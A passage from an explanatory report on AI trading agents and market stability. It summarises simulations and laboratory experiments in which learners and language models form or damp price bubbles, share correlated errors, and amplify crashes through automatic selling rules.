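Market makers can supply the missing resistance if they earn a large enough fee for taking the other side of the herd's orders. On their own, they shorten the average run of falls to 2.00 periods. But trend-following profit-seekers make market making less profitable, and when they have enough capital, all the market makers leave at once. In a version of the example where profit-seekers always join the herd, this happens when the profit-seekers' trading capital exceeds 0.51, compared with the herd's 0.3. The market makers return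 only when the profit-seekers' capital drops below 0.21.

The herd-followers in this model follow trends because their reward includes a bonus for following recent prices, not because they found it profitable. Aldridge shows that a large enough bonus makes trend-following the best choice whatever it earns. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents with that reward on two years of hourly cryptocurrency prices, and the agents unsurprisingly relied mainly on momentum.

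Agents rewarded for profit, with penalties for risk and frequent trading, relied more on how far the price had fallen from its recent high and on the returns of other currencies. Hourly returns had almost no momentum, so this is what one would expect if agents follow trends only when doing so is profitable. But the evidence is weak, because each set-up had only one training run and in two cases the profit-seeking agent stopped holding anything. The agents also trained separately on past prices that their orders couldn't change, so the experiments couldn't test whether they amplify price movements.

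### Many learners in one market

Learners that train together also disturb one another's training. Each learner has to experiment, and its experimental trades move the price. These moves look like information about the market to the other learners. Gufler and colleagues studied this effect by putting one, two or five learners in the same market.

A single small learner did fairly well, earning about 3.7% per period against 4.6% for the rational trader. Five learners with combined wealth equal to 10% of the company's value lost about 1.8% per period, whereas five rational traders would have gained 1.2%. The learners traded too much, as if each hadn't allowed for the others' orders.

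The researchers emphasise the harm done by other learners' experiments, but their own breakdown gives this a smaller part. Of the 3.0-point shortfall, they attribute 1.0 point to rivals experimenting during training. Another 2.9 points come from the difficulty of finding the best reply even to rivals whose policies no longer change. (The two add up to more than 3.0 because poorly trained rivals also leave more profit to be made.)

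Even these five learners made prices about 3% less volatile than they would have been with no AI traders, while the rational traders made them 4.6% less volatile. The one exception to the learners' steadying effect was when the number of shares for sale rose by 1% for one period. The price then fell by 1% without AI traders, by about 0.85% with the five rational ones, and by 1.005% with the five learners, who took the drop as a sign of weaker demand. Gufler and colleagues warn that learning problems could amplify shocks in this way, but the extra fall is tiny and smaller than the variation between the ten shares.

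*Stock price formation* (Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues, 2019) reports larger effects in a simulation where 500 learners trade one stock for the equivalent of about ten years. Each learner chooses a forecast that follows the trend, predicts a reversal or uses an average price. It also learns how to weigh that forecast against its own estimate of fundamental value. By the end, the most successful tenth relied more on fundamental value, and the least successful tenth relied more on past prices.

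Lussange and colleagues then changed how fast the agents learned. Higher learning rates led to many more crashes, which they defined as falls of more than 20%, but volatility stayed about the same. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's Q-learning model, a higher learning rate also raises the loop gain, but there the extra feedback increases volatility.

Aldridge's model gives one reason why such a change may not show up in volatility. A market whose traders follow the last price move can have exactly the same volatility as one whose traders oppose it just as strongly. In one example, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. Anyone monitoring learned traders should therefore check both how large price falls are and whether one fall tends to follow another.

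Copying had a stronger effect. Lussange and colleagues made some agents repeat the last order of whichever agent was richest at the time. As the share of copiers rose, crashes became far more frequent and trading volume collapsed, because so many agents placed orders on the same side. Volatility hardly changed until about half of the agents were copying. Replacing learners with random traders made crashes rarer, and they almost disappeared once more than half of the market traded at random. Random traders often buy when the learners all place sell orders.

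The researchers imposed the copying as a rule, so these results show the danger of crowding but not that learners would choose to crowd. Training a single policy for all agents doesn't necessarily make them crowd. In *Emergence from Emergence*, Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to trade for a whole market of agents that differed in risk tolerance, patience and quality of information. The network received these traits as inputs and learned to trade differently for each kind of agent. In the small model's terms, copies of one network can have different values of g if their inputs differ.

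Like real markets, their simulated market had occasional very large price moves, and its calm and turbulent periods tended to persist. But the market is a poor test of whether learners keep prices near value, because the reward penalised agents when the price strayed from value, and more so the longer the price stayed above or below it. A real trader has no such incentive unless the price is about to return to value.

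Learners that retrain on a market they have changed may never settle. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, repeatedly retrained neural forecasters on prices that their own trades had helped to set. Several of the forecasters' coefficients settled when each round reused the same random shocks, but they kept drifting when each round used new ones.

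## Language models forecasting prices in a laboratory market

The learners in the simulated exchanges started with no knowledge of markets, but language models may already have picked up habits from text. To find out, economists have tested them in experiments first designed for people. The participants only forecast prices, and a computer turns each forecast into an order. A participant who extrapolates therefore affects the market in the same way as a trader who follows the trend.

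### Six forecasters and one price

Cars Hommes and three co-authors ran the best-known version, in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Six people each advise a pension fund, which can leave its money in a bank at 5% interest per period or buy a stock that pays an average dividend of 3 per period. For 50 periods, each person forecasts the stock's price. The higher the forecast, the more stock the computer buys for that person's fund. The price is

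price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The participants know the interest rate, the average dividend and past prices, but not this formula or anyone else's forecasts. They could still work out the fundamental value, which is 3/0.05 = 60. At that price, the average dividend of 3 gives the same 5% return as the bank.

An exact forecast earns 1,300 points. The reward falls with the square of the error and reaches zero when the forecast misses by 7 or more.

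If everyone keeps forecasting 70, the price is 73/1.05, or about 69.5. Each forecast misses by less than 0.5 and earns 1,294 points, even though the stock is 16% too expensive. If everyone forecasts 50, the price is about 50.5. When everyone makes the same mistake, the price ends up close to their forecast, so they lose very few points for it.

Now suppose everyone forecasts the last known price plus s times its latest change. The market then follows the same equation as the small model of trend-followers and value traders, with

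G = s / 1.05 and K = 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 0.048

Swings die out if s is below 1.05 and grow if it is above. The pull towards value, K, comes only from the interest rate and is about half as strong as in the small model's table.

### Bubbles among people

Five of the six groups produced large bubbles, with prices up to about fifteen times the asset's value. Prices kept rising until forecasts reached a limit of 1,000, which the experimenters hadn't told participants about, and then crashed. The people in each group had come to extrapolate in similar ways, though they never saw one another's forecasts.

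A few unusual participants might have caused the bubbles in the six-person markets, since each person's forecast counts for a sixth of the average. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 21 to 32 people in each market (*Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, 2016). Six of the seven markets had large bubbles. In the five with the typical pattern, the first bubble peaked after 13 to 16 periods, compared with 22 to 38 in the small groups. Prices in the seventh market stayed below 100, perhaps because participants had read in the instructions that the first prices would probably be between 0 and 100.

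Larger groups didn't cancel out individual errors, because people tended to be wrong in the same direction. In the six markets with large bubbles, 56% to 69% of the average squared error came from the group's average forecast being wrong, and the rest came from differences between people. Of the 182 participants, 132 forecast a higher price for the second period than for the first before they had seen any prices, when they had no trend to extrapolate.

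In the six markets that had bubbles, nobody earned more than €3.60 out of a possible €25. One participant realised that extrapolating was earning her nothing and began forecasting zero to bring the price down. Forecasting 60 wouldn't have paid either while the price was in the hundreds.

### When higher forecasts lower the price

In some markets, forecasts have the opposite effect. If wheat farmers expect a high price, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Similarly, drivers who all expect a road to be clear will fill it.

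Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two kinds of market. They used these rules, plus a little random noise:

positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.5 under positive feedback but 50.5 under negative feedback, so the same forecast earns close to the maximum score in the first market and nothing in the second.

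The working-paper version, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes 78 people in 13 markets. In the six markets with negative feedback, prices usually settled near 60 within ten periods. In the seven with positive feedback, people agreed almost at once on a wrong forecast, and most prices swung slowly around 60.

Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, attributes the difference to the kinds of forecast that succeed under each type of feedback. Under positive feedback, extrapolated forecasts nearly come true, so people keep extrapolating. Under negative feedback, a shared forecast that is too high produces a price that is too low, so people's forecasts stay varied for about ten periods. This variety helps steady the price until they agree on 60.

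In the small model, extrapolation does badly under negative feedback. Because the price moves against the forecasts, forecasters who follow the trend affect it as contrarians would, and G is negative. If everyone extrapolated even slightly more than a fortieth of the latest change, the price would jump back and forth across 60 by ever larger amounts. Their forecasts would soon be on the wrong side of the price every time.

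del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran both markets with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. The table compares them with people. The trend coefficient is an estimate of s from the forecasts. The descriptions of price movements are for models that could see their three previous answers, at a high temperature.

| Forecasters | Prices under positive feedback | Trend coefficient | Prices under negative feedback | Trend coefficient |
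| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Swing around 60; some groups settle | 0.67 | Settle within about 10 periods | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Large, slow swings that don't settle | Above people's | Settle after about 25 periods | Near 0 |
| GPT-4 | Settle quickly, slightly above 60 | Close to people's | Settle after 10 to 15 periods | Near 0 |

The models extrapolated in one market but not the other, so their training text had not given them a fixed habit of expecting trends to continue. A coefficient of 0.67 is also consistent with prices that eventually settle. If forecasts start from the last price, this coefficient gives a G of about 0.64, which amplifies disturbances without making the market unstable.

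The models may have been responding to their instructions, which described how forecasts would affect the price, rather than to their results. Researchers could check this by giving models a wrong description and measuring how long they took to change their forecasts.

Every model saw all past prices, but how many of its own past answers GPT-4 could see also mattered. It failed to settle in either market when it could see only its latest answer and the reasoning behind it, but settled in both when it could see three or more previous answers.

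The reasons models gave for their forecasts weren't always reliable. In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the price stopped rising when one copy of the model lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that the upward trend would continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower forecast to randomness in the model's output, so chance may have helped end that bubble.

Real markets can combine both kinds of feedback. Higher house prices attract buyers who expect further rises, but also lead builders to build more. An LSE Business Review post describes laboratory housing markets in which bubbles disappeared once supply responded strongly enough to prices.

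### Fifteen models in the 2008 market

By 2025, several studies had suggested that language models would calm markets. Henning and co-authors and Muntoni each found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people. Ji Wang and co-authors found that newer reasoning models forecast fundamental value. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues tested 15 models in the 2008 market and found much more varied behaviour.

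They gave the models almost the same instructions as the people received, and began with markets of six copies of one model. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. Other reasonable definitions gave nearly the same classification. The table shows all five models that formed bubbles, the people from 2008, and three of the ten models that formed none. Time to peak is the number of periods from the start of the first bubble to its peak. Time to halve is the number of periods the price then took to fall below half that peak.

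| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average highest price | Time to peak | Time to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | – | – |
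| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or very near value. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. The other seven models formed no bubbles but didn't settle at value. GPT-4o Mini, for example, kept the price 26% too high on average. For each of these seven models, statistical tests showed systematic forecast errors in at least 79% of the copies.

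Qwen3-14B matched the people more closely than perfectly rational forecasters would have. Its bubbles were similar in size to the people's but grew about twice as fast and took more than twice as long to collapse.

Perfectly rational forecasters could in theory keep a bubble going. If the gap between price and value grows by exactly 5% per period and everyone expects this, every forecast comes true. But such a bubble would grow slowly, taking more than 90 periods to go from a gap of 10 to a price close to the limit. In most of the bubbles formed by four of the five models, the gap grew significantly faster than 5% per period, which is evidence of extrapolation. For the fifth model, o3, the gap grew significantly faster than 5% in only 17% of runs.

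### Why the middling models formed bubbles

The models that formed bubbles generally had mid-range scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. The strongest models tended to work out that the stock was worth 60, while the weakest extrapolated too cautiously to start a bubble.

How forecasters extrapolate also matters. Someone who sees prices of 100, 110 and 125 could add another 15 and forecast 140, or notice that the rises are getting larger and forecast 145. If everyone forecasts the second way, prices accelerate. Saxena and colleagues measured this tendency by showing every model the same gently accelerating prices. The models that formed bubbles had middling ability and made fairly aggressive forecasts. This pattern doesn't establish a cause, because there were only 15 models and they also differ in many other ways.

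Qwen3-14B provides better evidence because users can switch off the reasoning it writes before answering. It formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with reasoning off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs. So more reasoning can make a market less stable if the model uses it to extrapolate more cleverly rather than to estimate value.

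Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, found a similar effect in people. Under high time pressure, they used simpler forecasting rules, and prices stayed closer to value.

### Six different models in one market

In markets made up of copies of one model, 14 of the 15 models formed bubbles either in every run or in none. Qwen3-32B formed them in some runs but not others. Saxena and colleagues then put one copy each of Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini in the same market. This mixed market formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs, although only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had formed bubbles in single-model markets.

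| Outcome | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Bubble, large price swings only in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, large price swings only in the second half | 12% |
| Bubble, large price swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, little price movement | 30% |
| No bubble, more price movement | 18% |

Every run used the same models and instructions, so whether a bubble formed depended only on randomness in the models' answers. Lower temperatures reduce this randomness, but even at a temperature of 0.3, bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs and not in the others. In six of the 50 runs at the usual temperature, the market was relatively calm for 25 periods before prices became volatile, so a short trial could have missed the volatility.

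If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 657, even if the other four models had forecast the limit of 1,000. Prices went well above this, so at least one of the two must have changed its forecasts.

The small model also suggests that the two bubble-forming models produced bubbles only because other forecasters followed the trend too. If two forecasters extrapolate and the other four always forecast 60, the extrapolators influence the price only a third as much as six would, and swings grow only if s exceeds 3.15, rather than 1.05. The language models don't follow a simple linear rule, so these numbers are only a guide, but a minority can destabilise this market much more easily if the others start copying the trend.

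### From forecasting value to following the trend

The researchers put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how the forecasts changed. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting a price of 60. Once the price moved away from 60, those forecasts earned nothing, and both switched to following the trend.

They did so in different ways. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 Mini gradually moved from using value to using both value and trend, and then to extrapolation alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other forecasters' answers and basing its own on them.

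| Market | Newcomer's points per period | Points per period for each Qwen3-14B | Time to peak | Time to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more than its neighbours and made the bubbles rise and collapse faster, while GPT-5 Mini earned less and slowed them down. With GPT-5 Mini, the price took slightly longer to halve after the peak than it did with six copies of Qwen3-14B. Saxena and colleagues say that GPT-5 Mini dampened volatility, but bubbles still formed in every run with either newcomer.

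The switch makes sense for each forecaster. When five others are pushing the price to 500, a forecast of 60 is useless as a prediction of the price, even if it is a good estimate of value. But the switch also weakens the pull towards value. In the small model with six forecasters, one who always forecasts 60 raises the threshold for s from 1.05 to 1.26. If that forecaster starts extrapolating like the rest, the threshold falls back to 1.05.

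Profit-seekers in Aldridge's simulated market face a similar trap, because they gain from joining the herd only if enough others join. In both cases, an agent can follow trends because other agents do, even if it has no general tendency to extrapolate. Testing Gemini-3-Flash with copies of itself would not have revealed this, because its forecasts stayed at 60.

### The heuristic-switching model

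William Brock and Cars Hommes had described this kind of behaviour in people in the 1990s. In their heuristic-switching model, forecasters choose between a few simple rules and tend to move to whichever has recently done best. In a common version, the share of forecasters using rule i is

share of rule i = e^(U_i/T) / (sum of e^(U/T) over all the rules)

Here U measures how well a rule has done recently, and T, like the Q-learner's temperature, sets how random the choice is.

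Suppose T is 1,000 points and forecasters choose between two rules. The value rule always forecasts 60, and the other rule extrapolates the price trend. If the price is 61 and the extrapolators forecast 62, both forecasts miss by 1 and earn 1,273 points, so half of the forecasters choose each rule. If the price is 88 and the extrapolators forecast 86, they earn 1,194 points and the value rule earns nothing. About 77% of forecasters then extrapolate, which pushes the price further from value and makes the value rule even less accurate.

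When the price is near fundamental value, small chance events can therefore determine which forecasting rule becomes dominant. This may be why the market of six different language models formed bubbles in only about half of its runs, although nobody has fitted the switching model to those results.

The model does fit data from people. Anufriev and Hommes gave it four rules: one that moves each forecast part of the way towards the last price, two that extrapolate weakly or strongly, and one that combines the latest change with a long-run average. Hommes reports that simulated forecasters under negative feedback mostly adopted the first rule, which brought the price to 60. Under positive feedback, the extrapolating rules did well and kept the price swinging. Bao and colleagues found that the model could reproduce the typical bubbles in their larger groups.

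These forecasters extrapolate only while it works, whereas the simplest Q-learner buys after rises in any market. This makes each forecaster more sensible, but it isn't enough to keep a market stable when each one's extrapolation helps to make the others' forecasts come true.

### Limits of the forecasting experiments

Forecasters rewarded for accuracy have different incentives from traders seeking profit. A trader who expects the price to climb from 500 to 900 and then crash wants to sell near the top. A forecaster gains nothing from selling, because each forecast earns points only for being close to the price. The forecasters also can't run out of money or refuse to take part. Bubbles end at a price limit of 1,000, and without it they might have ended earlier or later.

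Paying people according to their profits doesn't seem to prevent bubbles, though. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment in which bubbles formed even more easily when people traded for themselves and kept their profits. Language models could behave differently, and experiments in which they place their own orders are a better test.

The models also adapted only within a run, because Saxena and colleagues showed them all past prices in that run and their own last two answers but never retrained them. The experiment therefore can't show whether a language model trained on the results of many bubbles would learn to bet against them, as Zhu and colleagues' trading agent did. But it does show that developers can't rule out changes in a language model's behaviour by freezing it. Although a frozen Q-learner stops responding to new returns, these models changed their forecasts when they read the latest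 prices.

Some models may have recognised the experiment. When the researchers showed them the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the 2008 paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe its main result. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it. This probably helped it predict the other forecasters, so its higher earnings may partly reflect knowledge it wouldn't have in a real market.

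Saxena and colleagues argue that recognition doesn't explain the main results. None of the models knew how high the human bubbles had gone, and among those that recognised the paper, o3 formed bubbles while Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60. Qwen3-14B, which behaved most like people, showed no sign of knowing the experiment. Still, all three models that stayed at value recognised either the paper or its result. A market with a different dividend, interest rate and price rule would test more fairly whether the models can work out value for themselves.

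The strongest models of late 2026 might also behave differently. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash are the cheaper versions in their families, and OpenAI and Google have since released more capable models. Better reasoning could help a new model calculate value, but it could also help the model predict what other forecasters will do, as Gemini-3-Flash did.

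## Language models that place orders: extrapolation, shared errors and forced selling

Unlike the forecasters in the laboratory markets, the language models in some other experiments place their own orders, with instructions to end up with as much money as possible.

### An auction for a share worth 14

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put 20 copies of one language model in a market for a single stock. Each copy starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, by the same calculation as in the forecasting markets. The instructions include this value and its calculation.

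In each period, the agents write down their plans, forecast the price and submit orders with price limits. They can't borrow or sell short. A computer then chooses the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want 3 shares at up to 16 and 2 more at up to 15. Sellers offer 2 shares at 14 or more, 2 at 15 or more and 1 at 17 or more. Two shares could trade at 14, four at 15 and three at 16, so the price is 15.

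Ouyang and Sui measured extrapolation by comparing agents' forecasts, in data from 14 models, with the returns of the previous four periods. After a 10% rise in the latest period, agents raised their forecast of the next return by about 1.2 percentage points and their forecast for ten periods ahead by about 4.4 points. If the price had risen by 10% in each of the four periods, the forecast of the next return was about 6 points higher.

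Some of these extrapolative forecasts may have been accurate, because the market adjusted gradually. Prices tended to rise after periods in which agents wanted to buy more shares than others offered.

Agents who expected higher returns were also more likely to buy. But for forecasts five periods ahead, the estimates imply that a 10% rise made an agent only about 1.3 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Agents were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. Human investors do this too, and this tendency, which economists call the disposition effect, works against trend-following. An agent's forecasts can therefore make it look like a stronger trend-follower than its orders do.

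### Smaller bubbles than among people

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had already run nearly the same market for 30 periods, with six models and with people. The table shows the typical gap between price and value in both experiments, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 20.7 | – |
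| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.03 |

Even the worst language models' typical errors were about half as large as the people's. Six of Ouyang and Sui's 14 models kept the price within about 0.6 of value, while another six had typical errors above 4.

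GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced the share almost correctly in Henning and colleagues' experiment but well above value in Ouyang and Sui's. This is surprising because Ouyang and Sui's agents knew the exact value, whereas Henning and colleagues mentioned only the final payment of 14 and left the agents to work out the rest. Neither paper explains the difference. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so chance may partly explain it, and so may other differences in wording.

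Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and from the same family, but the older model produced the largest bubbles and the newer one almost none. Ouyang and Sui suggest that updates to the architecture and tuning can change how a model trades. If so, later training could remove a tendency that a model learned from human writing.

Chance also affects prices when different models trade in the same market. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of their six models in one market. Prices stayed near value in two of three runs, and a bubble formed in the other. When Ouyang and Sui paired two models, the mispricing often fell between the levels each model produced alone, but some pairs mispriced about as much as the worse model did alone.

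*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices, markets of language models converged on the equilibrium price less well than markets of people did.

### Changing the instructions

Ouyang and Sui had another language model read the agents' notes and score them for 20 habits of thought. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote more about following momentum and about reselling to later buyers at a higher price. Some of this difference is inevitable, because an agent has no reason to discuss reselling an overpriced share unless it is overpriced.

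They obtained better evidence by changing the prompts. For each habit, they ran some markets in which every agent's prompt encouraged it and others in which every agent's prompt discouraged it. The results appear to be average prices, though the paper doesn't label them clearly. The figure was 16.96 without any added instruction.

| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following momentum instead of news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
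| Extrapolating instead of relying on value | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Encouraging momentum trading nearly tripled the overpricing, from about 3 to 8.3, and discouraging it halved the overpricing. Instructions about following the crowd made no significant difference. The price came closest to value when agents were more loss-averse, a bias that Ouyang and Sui had included as a possible cause of bubbles.

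The experimenters propose that regulators could require calming instructions in the prompts of AI traders. This would be harder in a real market than in the experiment, where the experimenters could direct agents to a known, constant value and change every agent's prompt at once. No real share has such a value, and a firm that told only its own agents to ignore trends might lose money while a bubble lasted.

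### Errors that don't cancel out

If one agent buys too much and another buys too little, their mistakes cancel out and the price hardly moves. Ross and colleagues calculated how much error remains when the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

They split each agent's order into two parts:

order = λ × (value − price) + r

Here λ measures how strongly the agent trades to close the gap between price and value, and r is everything else, such as a reaction to a trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. Suppose there are N agents, the variance of r is σ² for each of them, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the sum of all the r's is made up of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

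Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of agents, N, grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. The second term, ρσ², doesn't depend on N. Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor, because adding agents can't reduce the variance below it.

The estimate of the floor comes from seven language models' answers to 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model's five answers to a scenario were averaged, and the part that the gap explained was removed. What was left had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. The table shows the formula's results for these figures.

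| Number of models | Variance with this correlation | Variance if models were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The earlier finding that more capable models behave more alike also comes from this test. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they behaved.

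This evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models. Erratic answers from weak models may also be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, because such answers would have a low correlation with any other model's, even if the strong models shared no particular flaw.

The remaining part of an order isn't always a mistake either, and it could include trend-following. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the gap, so a shared habit of buying or of selling after rises would add to the floor. A high floor means larger shared disturbances to the price, but the market's stability still depends on G and K.

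### Accurate prices until everyone reads the same false story

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. The share's value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and later dropped to 90. The price stayed closer to the share's value as language models replaced random traders. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller with models that traded more aggressively, buying below value and selling above it.

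In every round, the agents saw an estimate of the share's value. A trader with a good estimate has less reason to look for clues in the trend, so the same models might follow trends more when the value is unclear. But knowing the value doesn't always prevent bubbles. Ouyang and Sui's agents knew it exactly, and several models still overpriced the share.

In another test, every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap rose to between five and seven times its size with random traders alone. All of the models' orders pushed the price towards value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments that share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

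An agent that fully believed the comments would think a £100 share was worth only about £77 to £80, and its trades would pull the price towards that wrong value. This can happen without trend-following or a high loop gain, and a strong pull towards value makes it worse. Using models from different companies would probably not have helped much, because all the agents read the same comments.

### AI wealth managers that sell automatically

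Suppose an AI wealth manager holds £60,000 of a client's £100,000 in shares and tries to keep the portfolio's volatility below 12% a year. If volatility rises to 16%, the manager sells £15,000 of the shares, leaving 12/16 of the previous amount, or £45,000. Volatility-control funds follow the same kind of rule.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated thousands of these managers trading 20 large American shares, with price movements drawn from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Half of the managers used a volatility rule like this one. Three in ten used a loss rule, which halved a client's shares when the portfolio had fallen more than 15% from its peak. The managers followed written rules and were not language models, but Kohli used Ross and colleagues' estimate to set how closely their opinions agreed, and data on chatbot use to set how many clients relied on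 each AI provider.

Kohli measured extreme selling by the five-day market fall that the managers' own trades caused in the worst 1% of cases. That fall was about 1.4% when the managers held 5% of the market and 2.2% when they held 15%. The fall was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as with traditional automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month.

The average correlation between clients' views was about 0.49, which made them equivalent to only about two independent investors (1/0.49), however many clients there were. But relying on fewer AI providers didn't increase extreme selling, and extrapolation hardly affected it. Extreme selling was 2.0% when the managers didn't extrapolate and 1.8% when they extrapolated three times as strongly as usual. It came mainly from the automatic rules, which managers acted on immediately, and from clients' tendency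 to consult their managers after large price moves.

For a rule like the portfolio insurance of 1987, Kohli's formula for the loop gain is

gain = α × π × (m − 1)e × impact

Here α is the managers' share of the market, π is the fraction of them using the rule, m is the same multiplier as in portfolio insurance and e is the fraction of a client's money in shares. Suppose the managers hold 10% of the market, half of them use the rule, m is 3 and e is 0.6. A 10% fall then makes them sell 0.6% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, those sales cause a further 3% fall, so the gain is 0.3. The gain would reach 1 if the managers held a third of the market.

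In most of Kohli's simulations the gain was much lower, partly because an order four times as large moved the price only twice as far. The estimated gain was only 0.06 even when impact was proportional to order size and the managers, who together held 20% of the market, all used automatic rules. The market became unstable in one test, where traders who normally take the other side of orders withdrew during turbulence and impact could triple. In one of the three runs, the price deviations grew without limit.

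The rules do the most damage in fast crashes. Kohli replayed past crises with AI managers holding 10% of the market. The managers made the 2020 fall, which was 39.7% without them, 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the slower fall of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, making the total fall about 1.5 points smaller.

### Which remedies worked

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on extreme selling |
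| --- | --- |
| Ten AI providers of equal size | Almost none |
| A large amount of random noise in each manager's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading orders over five days | −24% |
| A brake on the managers' combined trading | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the automatic rules | −52% |
| Spread orders, brake and varied settings together | −63% |

With varied settings, one manager might start selling when volatility reaches 10% and another at 15%, so they don't all sell on the same day. Varying the settings worked best against volatility rules. Spreading orders over several days worked better against loss rules, which require large sales all at once. Clients already reach a 15% loss at different times because they hold different proportions of shares, so varying the loss threshold adds little.

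The brake limited the managers' trades to 10% of normal daily volume once those trades exceeded 20% of it. The brake applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two changes. The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it prevented the runaway prices in the test where other traders withdrew.

Kohli didn't simulate traders who might predict the managers' sales. In 1987, some traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers, and a manager that spreads its orders over five days gives others more time to do the same. The simulation also leaves out investors who would buy because prices had fallen too far. Because of these two omissions, it could overstate or understate the danger.

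### Why shared models matter more in one simulation than the other

Ross and colleagues warn that capable models will make the same mistakes as one another, while Kohli finds that adding AI providers does nothing to prevent market-wide selling. These results are compatible because they come from different simulated markets.

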